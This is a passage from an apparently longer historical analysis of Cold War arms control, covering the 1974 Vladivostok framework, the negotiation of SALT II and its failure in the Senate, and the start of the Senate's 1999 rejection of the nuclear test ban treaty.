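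According to Kissinger, Brezhnev kept saying that he too needed the appearance of equality, which he did not think he had while the United States led in warheads. So a trade would probably not have been much easier to negotiate. Each government wanted compensation on the measure where it was behind, and each had generals who disliked giving up a lead.

Late in October Brezhnev offered Kissinger 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Kissinger had no military objection. He told Ford that the planned American force came to only 1,976 launchers and that the Soviet Union could not turn an extra 200 into a meaningful advantage. Although he had defended unequal ceilings in 1972, he now recommended insisting on equal numbers because of the "adverse political reaction" Ford would otherwise face. Only one senator had written the 1972 request for equal numbers, but by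 1974 both sides of the argument inside the government were taking it into account in their plans.

### The terms agreed at Vladivostok

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok, on the Soviet Pacific coast, on 23 and 24 November 1974. They agreed on a framework for a treaty to run until the end of 1985:

- **Delivery vehicles.** Each country could have 2,400, in any mix.
- **MIRVs.** Up to 1,320 of each country's missiles could carry them.
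- **New silos.** Neither country could build additional silos for intercontinental missiles, though both could modernise the missiles in existing ones.

A paper at the Reagan Library concludes that the Vladivostok accord met the demands of Congress and the Defense Department for equal aggregates. But it allowed the Soviet Union 1,320 missiles with MIRVs, whereas the trade that Kissinger had described in October would have left it with 1,050. The United States could have 400 more delivery vehicles than under the trade, but had no plans to build them. Moscow had never accepted the October numbers, however, so Ford did not give up an available deal.

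### What Moscow conceded

The larger surprise concerned forward-based systems, the negotiators' term for American aircraft in Europe and on carriers. Moscow had demanded since the first round of talks that these aircraft count toward the limits. By the autumn of 1974 Soviet negotiators no longer expected the United States to withdraw them, but they wanted extra launchers as compensation. They also wanted compensation for British and French missile submarines and for China's nuclear forces.

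Schlesinger thought the demand one-sided. The Soviet Union had about 600 shorter-range missiles, 400 cruise missiles and many medium bombers, and he doubted that American F-4 fighters had the range to reach Soviet cities. Kissinger thought the two sides' weapons were different, because most of the Soviet ones could not reach the United States, while American aircraft in Europe could reach the Soviet Union. Colby's CIA thought the Soviet cruise missiles lacked the guidance for an attack.

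At Vladivostok, Brezhnev set aside the claim for compensation until the end of 1985. The two sides left the aircraft out of the count, as Jackson had wanted in 1972, without Brezhnev agreeing that they were harmless or Washington agreeing to limit them.

Minutes of the National Security Council (1974) meeting of 2 December show that the administration was pleased with the agreement. Kissinger said it had got rid of the problem for ten years. When he added that the aircraft could do the Soviet Union a lot of damage in a first strike, Schlesinger said he hoped Kissinger would not use that argument publicly.

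### What the ceilings left out

The framework had no limit on throw-weight. Kissinger had proposed letting only 200 of the very large Soviet missiles carry MIRVs, but the Soviet generals refused to give up the right to more. Schlesinger accepted the result, telling Ford that the agreement did not permit the Soviet Union to outclass the United States, which could build larger missiles of its own if it chose.

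Two other gaps caused more trouble in the negotiations. The governments disagreed about whether the 2,400 limit should include the Soviet Backfire bomber and about how to count cruise missiles. These were small pilotless aircraft, and the United States had a clear technical lead in them. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained in 1975 that the American position would allow "11,000 free warheads" on cruise missiles outside the ceiling.

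By November 1975 American officials had drafted a way round both disputes. *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, held by the Ford Presidential Library, put the 2,400 and 1,320 limits into binding articles and left Backfire and cruise missiles of less than intercontinental range without limits for the time being. The cover note refers to signing an executive agreement rather than a treaty. At the American delegation's suggestion, the draft itself used the word "agreement" without settling what form the document would take. The negotiators had therefore not ruled out seeking approval from both houses, which was the easier route.

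### Did equal ceilings raise force levels?

According to the Defense Department's history, a common criticism of SALT was that its limits were only ceilings, so each country could increase its forces up to them. This looked plausible in late 1974. The United States had about 2,150 delivery vehicles and planned for a force of 1,976, so a ceiling of 2,400 left it plenty of room to expand.

Ford and Kissinger both treated the ceiling as a reason to spend. At the December meeting, Ford said that now they had set a cap, they would have to fight to keep American forces up to the agreed level. Kissinger warned that if Congress refused, it would be "buying perceived inferiority". A larger force need not be expensive, since Schlesinger had estimated in October that keeping old bombers and submarines in service alongside new ones would bring the total to 2,600 for about a billion dollars a year.

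The administration answered that the Soviet Union would have built even more without an agreement. According to Ford, the lowest, middle and highest intelligence projections of Soviet forces were all above 2,400. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because some of the projections assumed that the Soviet Union would pursue every attractive programme at close to its fastest past rate. The 2,400 ceiling required the Soviet Union to give up about 100 delivery vehicles, measured against Kissinger's working figure of 2,500.

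Later numbers do not support the criticism in its simple form. In the data exchanged with the SALT II treaty in June 1979, the United States declared 2,283 delivery vehicles, including bombers in storage, and the Soviet Union declared 2,504. The American total included 1,710 missile launchers, the same number as in 1972. The United States had 1,046 launchers for MIRVed missiles and the Soviet Union had 752, so neither country had reached the MIRV ceiling.

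The Soviet Union had not yet deployed any MIRVed missiles when Brezhnev agreed to the limit of 1,320. It could add hundreds of them, each with several warheads, without violating the framework. That growth was already under way, so the equal ceilings did not cause it, but they were too high to stop it. Kissinger had tried for a limit of 700 five months earlier.

### Jackson's objections and the March 1977 proposal

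The limits met the wording of Jackson's own amendment, since they were equal, covered intercontinental forces and left out the aircraft in Europe. He still attacked the accord, arguing that the ceilings were too high to reduce the arms race and that the Soviet Union would keep its advantage in throw-weight. At the December meeting Schlesinger blamed Jackson's camp for feeding the early criticism in the press. The State Department's *Preface* to volume XXXIII describes Jackson as a "constant thorn" in the side of the White House and its negotiators.

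Jackson had already raised throw-weight in 1972, though not in the text of his amendment. The objection that the ceilings were too high went further beyond the amendment, which opposed American limits lower than the Soviet ones but did not address whether both should come down. Ford's officials had secured the kind of equality they thought senators would ask for, yet Jackson could still reject the result without contradicting anything he had put to a vote.

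Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and wanted lower numbers than Ford had accepted. In February Jackson sent him a long private memorandum, urging him not to settle for the Vladivostok terms and to seek real cuts in the large Soviet missiles. In March the secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took a proposal to Moscow that included much of what Jackson wanted. It would have lowered the ceiling on delivery vehicles from 2,400 to between 1,800 and 2,000, and cut the largest Soviet missiles from about 300 to 150. Jackson's memorandum may have encouraged Carter, but it was probably not the main reason for the proposal, since Carter had already decided, as he put it, to wipe the slate clean.

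Vance also brought a fallback proposal that stayed close to the Vladivostok terms and postponed the disputes over the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles. The Soviets rejected both proposals as inconsistent with their understanding of what Ford and Brezhnev had agreed, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Brezhnev had fought hard for the Vladivostok deal and did not want to discard it just because Americans had elected a new president.

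The deep cuts were also much less equal than the ceiling. From the 1974 totals, a limit of 2,000 would have required the Soviet Union to give up about 500 delivery vehicles and the United States about 150, many of them old bombers it already planned to retire. Only the Soviet Union had very large missiles to cut. Carter asked for a limit of 2,000 or less without a visible American build-up. Kissinger had warned Ford in October 1974 that Moscow might agree to something between 2,250 and 2,500, but that pushing towards 2,000 would need a confrontation backed by such a build-up.

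After the rejection, the negotiators went back to the Vladivostok numbers and, over the next two years, agreed on a somewhat lower final ceiling and on separate limits for some kinds of missile. These changes did not give the United States the equality in throw-weight that Jackson wanted.

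## Why SALT II never reached a Senate vote

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. The treaty allowed both countries the same total number of missiles and bombers, as Jackson's amendment had asked, but Jackson still opposed it. Its supporters spent six months looking for 67 votes, and at the start of 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put it aside.

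### The terms of June 1979

The treaty set four nested ceilings. The table compares them with the forces the two governments declared at the signing, as given in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

| What the ceiling covered | Limit for each country | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
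| Launchers for MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers for MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers for MIRVed land-based missiles | 820 | 550 | 608 |

To meet the lower overall ceiling by the end of 1981, the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 254 launchers or bombers, and the United States 33. The Soviet Union could still have added 448 launchers for MIRVed missiles.

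Each country could also deploy one new type of land-based missile, with no more than ten warheads. A protocol that would expire at the end of 1981 banned the deployment of mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and of long-range cruise missiles based on land or at sea.

The rules on the largest missiles used the same words for both countries but affected them very differently. Neither could build new fixed launchers, convert launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, or put heavy missiles on mobile launchers. The United States had no heavy missiles, so the rules barred it from acquiring any, while the Soviet Union could keep its 308 SS-18s, each with up to ten warheads. *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, an article on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, emphasized this contrast.

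According to *SALT I Revisited* (1979), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, American negotiators had tried to get the heavy missiles cut but gave up after repeated Soviet refusals. The line between light and heavy missiles had also moved. In 1974 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-19, which was more than 60% larger in volume than the missile it replaced. American officials had thought the 1972 agreement ruled out such an increase, but SALT II counted the SS-19 as a light missile.

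### The Backfire bomber

The treaty left out the Backfire, a supersonic Soviet bomber that weighed about two-thirds as much as the American B-1. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) follows the argument over it through five years of negotiation. American agencies agreed that the bomber could probably reach the United States without refuelling, though only just. Studies of its range assumed a one-way flight at high altitude. The agencies also agreed that its main job was to attack targets in Europe and at sea, and the Soviet Union was sending about half of the aircraft to its navy.

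The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency saw no chance that Moscow would agree to count the Backfire bomber under the treaty's ceiling. The Soviet Union would have had to scrap another weapon for each Backfire counted, and it would have revived its demand to count American aircraft in Europe. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, cared more about protecting American cruise missiles than about counting the Backfire.

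The negotiators settled for a Soviet promise about the Backfire bomber. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Backfire was a medium-range bomber and that the Soviet Union would not increase production or give the plane intercontinental range, even by refuelling it in flight. Carter asked him to confirm that the current production rate was 30 a year. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, refused to answer, and the two delegations argued into the next day before Brezhnev confirmed the figure.

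Lawyers in the Senate disliked this arrangement. The statement had no Soviet signature, and in it the Soviets promised not to give the Backfire a capability that American analysts thought it already had. Croker considers the bomber far from the most important issue in the treaty, but it was one of the easiest to explain to voters. Senators who wanted to vote no could talk about an uncounted aeroplane more easily than about throw-weight.

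### Equal totals, unequal forces

SALT II met the plainest reading of the 1972 request, because the American ceiling was no lower than the Soviet one. Jackson and his allies thought comparing ceilings left out too much. Two of the best-known allies had worked on the negotiations. Paul Nitze now belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a group that warned of growing Soviet military power. Lieutenant General Edward Rowny had represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, then retired and testified against the treaty.

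Heavy missiles were the critics' best case under the amendment's wording. The treaty allowed the Soviet Union 308 heavy missile launchers and the United States none, so it set a lower American limit on an intercontinental weapon. In 1974 Schlesinger had reassured Ford that the United States could build larger missiles if it chose, but SALT II removed that choice for the largest class. The ban mattered less by Jackson's own standard of freedom to mix forces, however, because the United States could fill its share of the ceiling with other weapons, including a new missile with ten warheads.

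Jackson had told Carter in 1977 that the Soviet Backfire bomber should count toward the ceiling, "pure and simple". If the Soviet Union built 400 of them, as some in Congress expected, it could have 2,650 missiles and bombers able to reach the United States, despite a ceiling of 2,250. This was a reasonable complaint about the size of Soviet forces, but it was weaker as evidence that the treaty's limits were unequal, because the treaty did not stop the United States from building a similar bomber. Carter had told Gromyko in 1978 that the United States reserved the right to do so. The only agreed restriction on such aircraft applied to the Soviet Union.

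Nitze thought the treaty limited the wrong things. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979), which quotes both supporters and opponents, includes his forecast that from 1978 to 1985 the number of Soviet warheads would double and the number of American warheads would increase by half. He expected the Soviet ability to destroy protected targets such as missile silos to grow tenfold, and the American ability fourfold. Rowny told the Foreign Relations Committee on 12 July that, for the first time, the United States would be unable to maintain parity.

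Growth rates alone don't show who ends up ahead. If the United States still had the two-to-one lead in warheads that Kissinger had claimed in 1972, Nitze's figures would leave it with three warheads for every two Soviet ones. His forecast about silos was more worrying because it related to the old fear of a surprise attack on Minuteman. But the amendment had mentioned neither warheads nor accuracy. Nitze was asking whether the two forces would be equal in 1985, which was a much harder test to meet than whether the treaty allowed each country the same number of launchers.

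### The administration's answer

Brown and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, wanted senators to compare the treaty with what the Soviet Union would build without it. Vance estimated that the Soviets could have 3,000 launchers by 1985, 750 more than the treaty allowed. George Seignious, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought they could have more than 1,100 MIRVed land-based missiles, compared with the treaty's limit of 820.

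John Lehman, a critic of the treaty, put this last figure at no more than about 900. He argued that the Soviet Union was already spending close to what it could afford, so the ceilings would mostly remove 200 to 300 old missiles. Edward Luttwak, another critic, also argued that the weapons Moscow would have to scrap were old, some dating from the 1950s. The disagreement resembled the one in 1972 over how much the freeze had prevented and was just as hard to settle.

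Brown described the aim as "essential equivalence". The historian Matthew Oyos explains that this required equal overall strategic capability, but not equality in each type of weapon. It was close to Muskie's "overall equality" of 1972. The treaty set equal totals, as Jackson had demanded, but the administration had to justify the differences within those totals by using an idea of equality that Jackson had defeated.

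Brown made modest claims for the treaty. When he announced the end of negotiations in May, he said that "none of the challenges we face would be less without the treaty" and that some would be considerably greater, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. He and Vance admitted that SALT II would not make Minuteman missiles safe from attack, and they hoped that a third round of talks would bring deeper cuts.

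The Joint Chiefs had argued throughout that the Backfire should count. In 1978 their chairman, General David Jones, proposed that the United States "count or counter" it, by either including the bomber in the total or paying for better air defences. The Chiefs eventually accepted its exclusion. By Croker's account, they could live with the result and thought renegotiation would do more harm than good. They valued the limit of 30 Backfires a year and the American right to build an equivalent. Russell Dougherty, a retired general who had commanded the Strategic Air Command, also disliked the omission but told senators that "we didn't negotiate a better one, we negotiated this one".

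### Counting to 67

The first warning had come two years earlier, in the 1977 vote on Paul Warnke, Carter's nominee to lead the negotiations. Warnke had worked at the Pentagon in the 1960s, and opponents thought he would be too soft on Moscow. The Senate confirmed him by 58 votes to 40, since a nomination needs only a simple majority. But as Platt (1982) points out in *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, 40 was six more than the number needed to block a treaty. A vote against Warnke did not commit a senator to vote against his treaty, which did not yet exist, but the administration now knew that it would have to win over some of those 40 senators.

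As the campaign for the treaty began, Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted 40 senators strongly in favour, 10 leaning that way, 20 firmly against, 10 probably against and 20 undecided, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. The treaty was in a weak position even though likely supporters outnumbered likely opponents 50 to 30. If everyone leaning one way stayed there, supporters needed 17 of the 20 undecided senators to reach the required two-thirds majority, while opponents needed only four to block it.

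The Foreign Relations Committee, under Frank Church of Idaho, held hearings through the summer and approved the treaty in November by 9 votes to 6. The same 60% majority in the full Senate would have fallen short of the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty.

The committee tried to strengthen the Soviet promise on the Backfire bomber without changing the treaty's text. It sorted its conditions into three groups: those that needed no Soviet response, those that required formal notice to Moscow, and those that required explicit Soviet agreement before the treaty could take effect. The third group included a reservation that Brezhnev's statement on the Backfire was legally binding. The committee also decided to notify Moscow that a significant increase in the bomber's range or payload would justify American withdrawal. It rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters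 of a delivery vehicle and each American FB-111 bomber as half of one. The treaty's supporters called this a killer amendment because the Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused it.

The Armed Services Committee was much more hostile. It had no formal authority over treaties, and its members had planned only to hold hearings. Ten of them, including Jackson and the Texas Republican John Tower, then voted to publish a report on the treaty. The other seven voted "present" and objected that a report intruded on the Foreign Relations Committee's work. The draft called the Soviet assurances on the Backfire false and said that adding them to the treaty would only mislead the public. In an oral history, Rowny recalls that the report listed more than a dozen serious errors in the treaty that the report's supporters wanted corrected first.

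The 10–0 vote makes the committee look more united than it was. The seven included Carl Levin of Michigan and Sam Nunn of Georgia. Levin wanted a firmer Soviet commitment on the Backfire but was ready to vote for the treaty without it. Nunn was undecided and mainly concerned about defence spending.

### The price of support

Nunn opposed the treaty unless Carter showed he was committed to a stronger defence. According to Croker, Nunn wanted military spending to rise by around 5% a year for five years. The demand was awkward for Carter, who had campaigned in 1976 on cutting the military budget by $5 billion to $7 billion. But Nunn was an influential Democrat on military matters, and he didn't object much to the Backfire bomber, which he thought would be wasted on an attack on the United States. Unlike Jackson, he was asking for something Carter could provide without renegotiating with the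 Soviet Union.

The other main concession made to win votes for the treaty was the MX, a land-based missile with more warheads and better accuracy than Minuteman. The treaty permitted the MX because it allowed each country one new type of land-based missile. Robert Byrd, the Democratic leader in the Senate, endorsed SALT II in late October after Carter assured him in writing that he would press ahead with the MX and new cruise missiles (Guidry, 1979, *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd*, Washington Star).

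Carter and Brown also set out a five-year defence programme. Nineteen senators, eleven Republicans and eight Democrats including Nunn, wrote to Carter about the treaty and praised the two men's statements on the programme. They also raised doubts about the treaty's terms and the shift in the military balance, so the programme's extra money had not resolved all their concerns. In his reply of 17 December, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter (1979) offered to begin meetings soon and said he was confident of finding common ground.

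These promises weakened one argument for SALT II, which officials had presented partly as a way to save money. Leslie Gelb of the State Department said that spending on strategic forces would rise by 20 to 40% with the treaty and by 50 to 60% without it. The more Carter spent to win votes, the smaller that saving would be. Platt names George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire among the senators who might have backed the treaty but doubted that it did enough for arms control, and another new missile was unlikely to reassure them.

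### Weighing the explanations

The revolution in Iran made the treaty harder to verify by closing American stations that had monitored Soviet missile tests. Malcolm Toon, the ambassador in Moscow, would not endorse the treaty until intelligence officials briefed him in Washington. He then testified that the United States would detect any Soviet violation large enough to affect the strategic balance, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *The SALT II Treaty* (1979). The Senate Intelligence Committee also reached a generally favourable judgement, which Platt reports many senators found persuasive.

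John Glenn of Ohio remained unconvinced that the United States could verify Soviet compliance. In November 1977 he had asked the administration for a simple chart showing how well it could monitor each type of weapon, and he did not receive one until June 1978. In October 1979 he proposed that Moscow agree not to obstruct American monitoring of signals from its test missiles and to give notice of tests within its borders. The Foreign Relations Committee rejected both proposals. The treaty lost some support over verification, eventually including Glenn's, but the evidence does not suggest that these doubts alone would have defeated it.

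Carter was in a weak position to win support for the treaty. His approval had fallen below 40% in 1978. He had also cancelled the B-1 and put off the neutron bomb, which made it harder for him to vouch for a treaty with Moscow. Platt blames the treaty's failure more on poor political management than on its contents. At a closed hearing in October 1977, Vance knew so little about the details that Nunn asked who was in charge of the negotiations. In 1978 Carter campaigned against Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, who might have brought eight to ten moderate Republicans with him if he had supported the treaty. The following spring Baker offered to act as a go-between with doubtful senators, and the administration turned him down. Baker was preparing to run for president, so he might have opposed the treaty anyway.

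In September 1979, news of a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba set the treaty back for a time, but public support had already been falling. In polls by NBC and the Associated Press, the share in favour fell from 72% in April to 50% in July. News of the brigade could account for only the further drop to 43% in September.

Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran on 4 November. The crisis had nothing to do with the treaty's terms, and the Foreign Relations Committee still issued its favourable report about two weeks later. The crisis probably hurt the treaty mainly by making Carter look powerless while he was asking undecided senators to trust his judgement.

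Public opinion was moving away from parity. In a July 1978 Harris poll, more Americans wanted the United States to be as strong as the Soviet Union than wanted it to be stronger. By October 1979, 49% wanted it to be stronger and 43% were content with equal strength. Many voters now wanted more than the equality Jackson's amendment had called for, and Moscow would not have accepted a treaty that gave the United States superiority. Even a treaty that counted the Backfire bomber and cut the heavy missiles would have faced this problem.

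It is hard to say how many senators the equality argument persuaded. It gave opponents a reason to reject the treaty even though its ceilings were equal, and it probably explains much of the firm opposition that Cranston found at the start. But twenty senators were still undecided after years of hearing about heavy missiles. Some, such as Nunn, cared more about what the United States would build than about the numbers in the treaty.

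### Was the treaty already dead?

Rowny recalls that SALT II had only about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for several months before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December. On this view, the invasion gave Carter a respectable reason to abandon a vote he was going to lose. Croker gives this account some support, writing that Carter had the treaty moved to the bottom of the Senate's calendar because it lacked the votes, not because of Cuba or Afghanistan.

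Croker's dates are doubtful, though. He places Carter's request shortly after the committee approved the treaty in November, but on 17 December Carter was still writing to senators about preparations for a floor debate. Rowny had campaigned against the treaty and went on to advise Ronald Reagan, so he had reason to remember it as hopeless.

The reports from October also suggest that the treaty still had a chance. Guidry wrote on 26 October that it had probably passed its last major obstacle in committee, where Church had "eight unshakable votes" to stop killer amendments. Byrd had just endorsed it and was inclined to hold a vote that year, win or lose. A Senate source said the floor vote was "too close to call", though even supporters told Guidry that the treaty was in serious trouble there.

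Both accounts can be largely right. The treaty had 55 votes, a majority but still 12 short of the 67 it needed. The most obvious candidates for those 12 were the nineteen senators who wrote to Carter, although some of them may already have been among the 55. Carter could still have won, but only by persuading most of the remaining undecided senators after a year in which public opinion had moved against him. The invasion ended that effort, but it does not explain why he was still short of votes six months after the signing.

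Delay may therefore have been the most damaging mistake. The Press' *S.A.L.T. push in Senate* (1979) reported in July that the full Senate expected to take up the treaty by October. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, later thought that it would probably have passed if the negotiators had finished eight to twelve months earlier. Platt argues that they nearly finished in the autumn of 1977. Brzezinski was defending his own administration's treaty, but his view fits the polls, which still showed high support in the spring of 1979. Carter had lost time at the outset by proposing deep cuts in March 1977, and opponents later compared the final treaty unfavorably with that proposal.

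### Observance without ratification

On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay consideration of the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Senate never voted on it. Carter said the United States would keep to its terms anyway, although in March he suggested he might change his mind. Another *Editorial Note* from the Office of the Historian records that, after losing the election that November, he met Reagan and listed the advantages of honouring the treaty.

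Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed", but he mostly followed it for almost six years. The United States exceeded the limits in late 1986, when he continued to fit B-52 bombers with cruise missiles without dismantling other weapons to compensate. The treaty had been due to expire at the end of 1985. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation concludes that both countries honoured its terms until 1986. Some senators accused the Soviet Union of breaking other provisions, but even in 1987 supporters of the limits could still say there was no evidence it had exceeded those on missile launchers.

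Informal observance still gave the United States less than ratification would have. Because the treaty never entered into force, the Soviet Union had no legal duty to dismantle the 254 launchers and bombers above the lower ceiling, and the Senate's reservation on the Backfire could not take effect.

In 1987 the Senate considered a proposal to require Reagan by law to comply with key parts of SALT II. Senators voted 55 to 44 to keep the proposal alive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II*. Rowny thought the treaty had about that many votes in 1979. That was enough to win a vote on a defence bill, but well short of the two-thirds the treaty needed.

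## The 1999 rejection of the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions by every country that joins and sets no numerical limits. When it reached the Senate floor in October 1999, nobody could complain that it gave the United States a lower limit than its rivals. Opponents argued instead that the equal ban would put the United States at a disadvantage, because it would obey the ban more strictly than others and had more need of tests. Supporters thought the ban would favour the United States. The treaty won only 48 votes, fewer than SALT II probably had when Carter shelved it.

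### What the treaty bans

Under the test ban treaty, each party promises not to carry out any nuclear explosion, allow one anywhere under its control, or help anyone else carry one out (Kuchta, 2001, *A Closer Look*). Earlier treaties were narrower. A 1963 agreement banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. A 1974 agreement limited the yield, or explosive force, of American and Soviet underground tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT.

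The CTBT sets no minimum yield for the explosions it bans. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China understand it to forbid any experiment that produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). They can still carry out "subcritical" experiments, which do not produce such a reaction.

A network of 321 stations monitors for signs of explosions, and once the treaty is in force its members can ask for inspections on the ground. The ban has no end date and allows no reservations, although a country can withdraw if it decides its "supreme national interests" require it. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The negotiators chose countries they thought could build at least a crude bomb.

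Bill Clinton signed the test ban treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so ratification would not have required it to stop anything it was doing, but it would have given up the right to resume testing.

### Who would lose more under an equal ban

Some opponents worried mainly about cheating. They expected the United States to carry out no nuclear explosions while other countries tested in secret at yields too low to detect. Paul Robinson, director of Sandia National Laboratories, one of the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, warned senators that this would put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage".

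Opponents also thought that the United States had more to lose even if everyone complied. *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* (Owens, 1999) put the average age of American warheads at 14 years and said most were designed to last 20. The warheads' metals, chemicals and radioactive materials deteriorate in ways that designers cannot always predict. Owens, a professor at the Naval War College, also wanted to keep the option of testing new weapons for unforeseen threats.

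Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who led the opposition, extended this argument to America's allies. Many countries rely on American nuclear protection instead of building their own weapons. Kyl argued that if these countries came to doubt that American warheads would work, some might build their own, and the treaty would have encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons it was meant to stop. Russia and China had few allies that relied on them in this way, so they had less to lose from doubts about their own warheads.

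Supporters argued that a ban would stop every country roughly where it was, with the United States ahead. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about half the world total. It was also spending $4.5 billion a year on "stockpile stewardship", a programme to maintain warheads through inspections, computer simulations, laser experiments and tests of components. Spurgeon Keeny, president of the Arms Control Association, spoke at a press conference the day after the vote, which the association published as *Damage Assessment*. He said that Russia could not duplicate this programme even on a small scale, and that China's weapons programme was much less mature. The weapons establishments in Russia and China had resisted the ban.

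Keeny's comparison also partly helped the opponents. If Russia would struggle to maintain its warheads without tests, it would have more reason than the United States to carry out small tests in secret. The supporters therefore had to show both that the American programme would work and that undetected tests would be little use to other countries.

### Keeping warheads reliable without tests

The most important witnesses on the first point were the directors of the three weapons laboratories. They had issued a supportive statement when Clinton visited Los Alamos in February 1998, but they sounded much less sure when they testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. They said the country was heading into "uncharted waters", with no guarantee that stewardship would succeed. Bruce Tarter of Lawrence Livermore called stewardship an excellent bet but not a sure thing.

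Carl Levin, the Michigan Democrat who had been ready to vote for SALT II in 1979, then got the directors to say they supported the treaty on two conditions. Congress had to fund the programme in full, and the Senate had to adopt six safeguards that Clinton had announced in 1995. The next day the directors said in a joint statement that they were "confident" a well-funded programme could maintain the deterrent without tests. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* reports both the testimony and the statement.

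The testimony and the statement are consistent, because the directors were confident but would not promise success. Senators quoted the part that supported their position, with opponents citing the doubts on the floor the next day and supporters citing the confidence.

James Schlesinger, who had argued for equal missile totals as defence secretary in 1974, testified against the treaty. He said that confidence in the warheads would inevitably decline without tests, and that the stewardship programme would not be fully working for another ten years. He was especially critical of making the ban permanent.

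Trent Lott, the Republican leader, and Kyl cited a 1987 Livermore report to show how much tests had mattered. A third of the warhead designs introduced since 1958 had needed tests after deployment to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, or a quarter of all designs, only testing had revealed the problem.

Daryl Kimball, who directed a coalition campaigning for the treaty, answered with a 1996 study by the three laboratories. He reports in the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* that the laboratories recorded about 830 defects in deployed weapons between 1958 and 1993 and discovered fewer than 1% of them in nuclear tests. Since 1970, only one test in 387 had detected a flaw caused by ageing.

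Both sets of figures could be right, because the Livermore report counts designs while the later study counts individual defects. A single serious defect can affect every warhead of a given design. The Livermore report also included problems with designs that had never worked properly, which matter less for an arsenal of well-tested warheads. Kimball's figures are more relevant to the narrower question of ageing.

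After finding a fault, engineers also need to know that the repair works. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had worked on nuclear weapons, told the Foreign Relations Committee that engineers could remake worn parts to the original specifications, as often as necessary, and have a weapon as good as the day it was made. This was a good answer for existing warheads if the laboratories resisted the temptation to change the materials or the design, but it did not address Owens's wish to be able to test new warheads.

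General Henry Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported the treaty, as did the vice chairman, the heads of the four services and four former chairmen. A few years earlier, the Chiefs had considered 15 further tests over four years to make some warheads safer in accidents, but the Pentagon, the Navy and the Air Force had decided that the improvements were not worth the cost.

The Chiefs' support depended on the six safeguards. Five committed the government to maintain the stewardship programme, the laboratories, the ability to resume testing, research on monitoring, and intelligence on foreign weapons. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify an essential type of warhead. The safeguards were a concession made to win support, like the Trident submarine in 1972 and the MX missile in 1979. They helped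 to persuade the generals and the laboratory directors, but very few Republican senators.

### Whether small tests would matter

The CIA said before the vote that it might not be able to detect small explosions, according to Owens. Critics of the treaty said the agency could not tell whether Russia was already carrying out low-yield tests at its Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya. A country could also muffle a test's seismic waves by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling that makes the explosion seem smaller. William Cohen, Clinton's defence secretary, who had opposed a comprehensive ban as a senator, admitted that "we would not be able to detect every evasively conducted test".

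The two sides largely agreed that a country could hide a very small test, but they disagreed about whether it would gain anything. Cohen and Shelton said that tests small enough to escape detection were not militarily significant. Kimball explained that a test with a yield below a few hundred tons of TNT does not show whether a two-stage thermonuclear weapon, the kind that makes up most modern arsenals, will work properly. In 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, had found that the very smallest experiments would do little to help anyone develop a new type of weapon.

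Robinson thought that tests below a thousand tons could be useful for certain designs, and that monitors would probably never identify all of them. His claim is compatible with Kimball's, since a test can teach designers something without proving that a whole weapon works. But "intolerable disadvantage" is a much stronger claim. For it to be true, a country would have to learn enough from tiny explosions to overcome an American lead built on a thousand tests, and no one explained how in the public testimony.

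Clinton argued that the treaty would at least improve the chances of detection. Without it, the United States would still have to watch Novaya Zemlya but would have no right to ask for an inspection there. Owens replied that detection would achieve little if governments did not act on the violations they found. He said that Washington had punished neither China for sending missiles to Pakistan nor North Korea for breaking a nuclear agreement. His doubt about enforcement was reasonable, but rejecting the treaty would not make governments more willing to punish violations.

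### How the treaty came to a vote

For two years the Senate hardly discussed any of this. Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on the treaty until Clinton sent him two unrelated agreements that Helms wanted to defeat, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and an agreement on missile defence.

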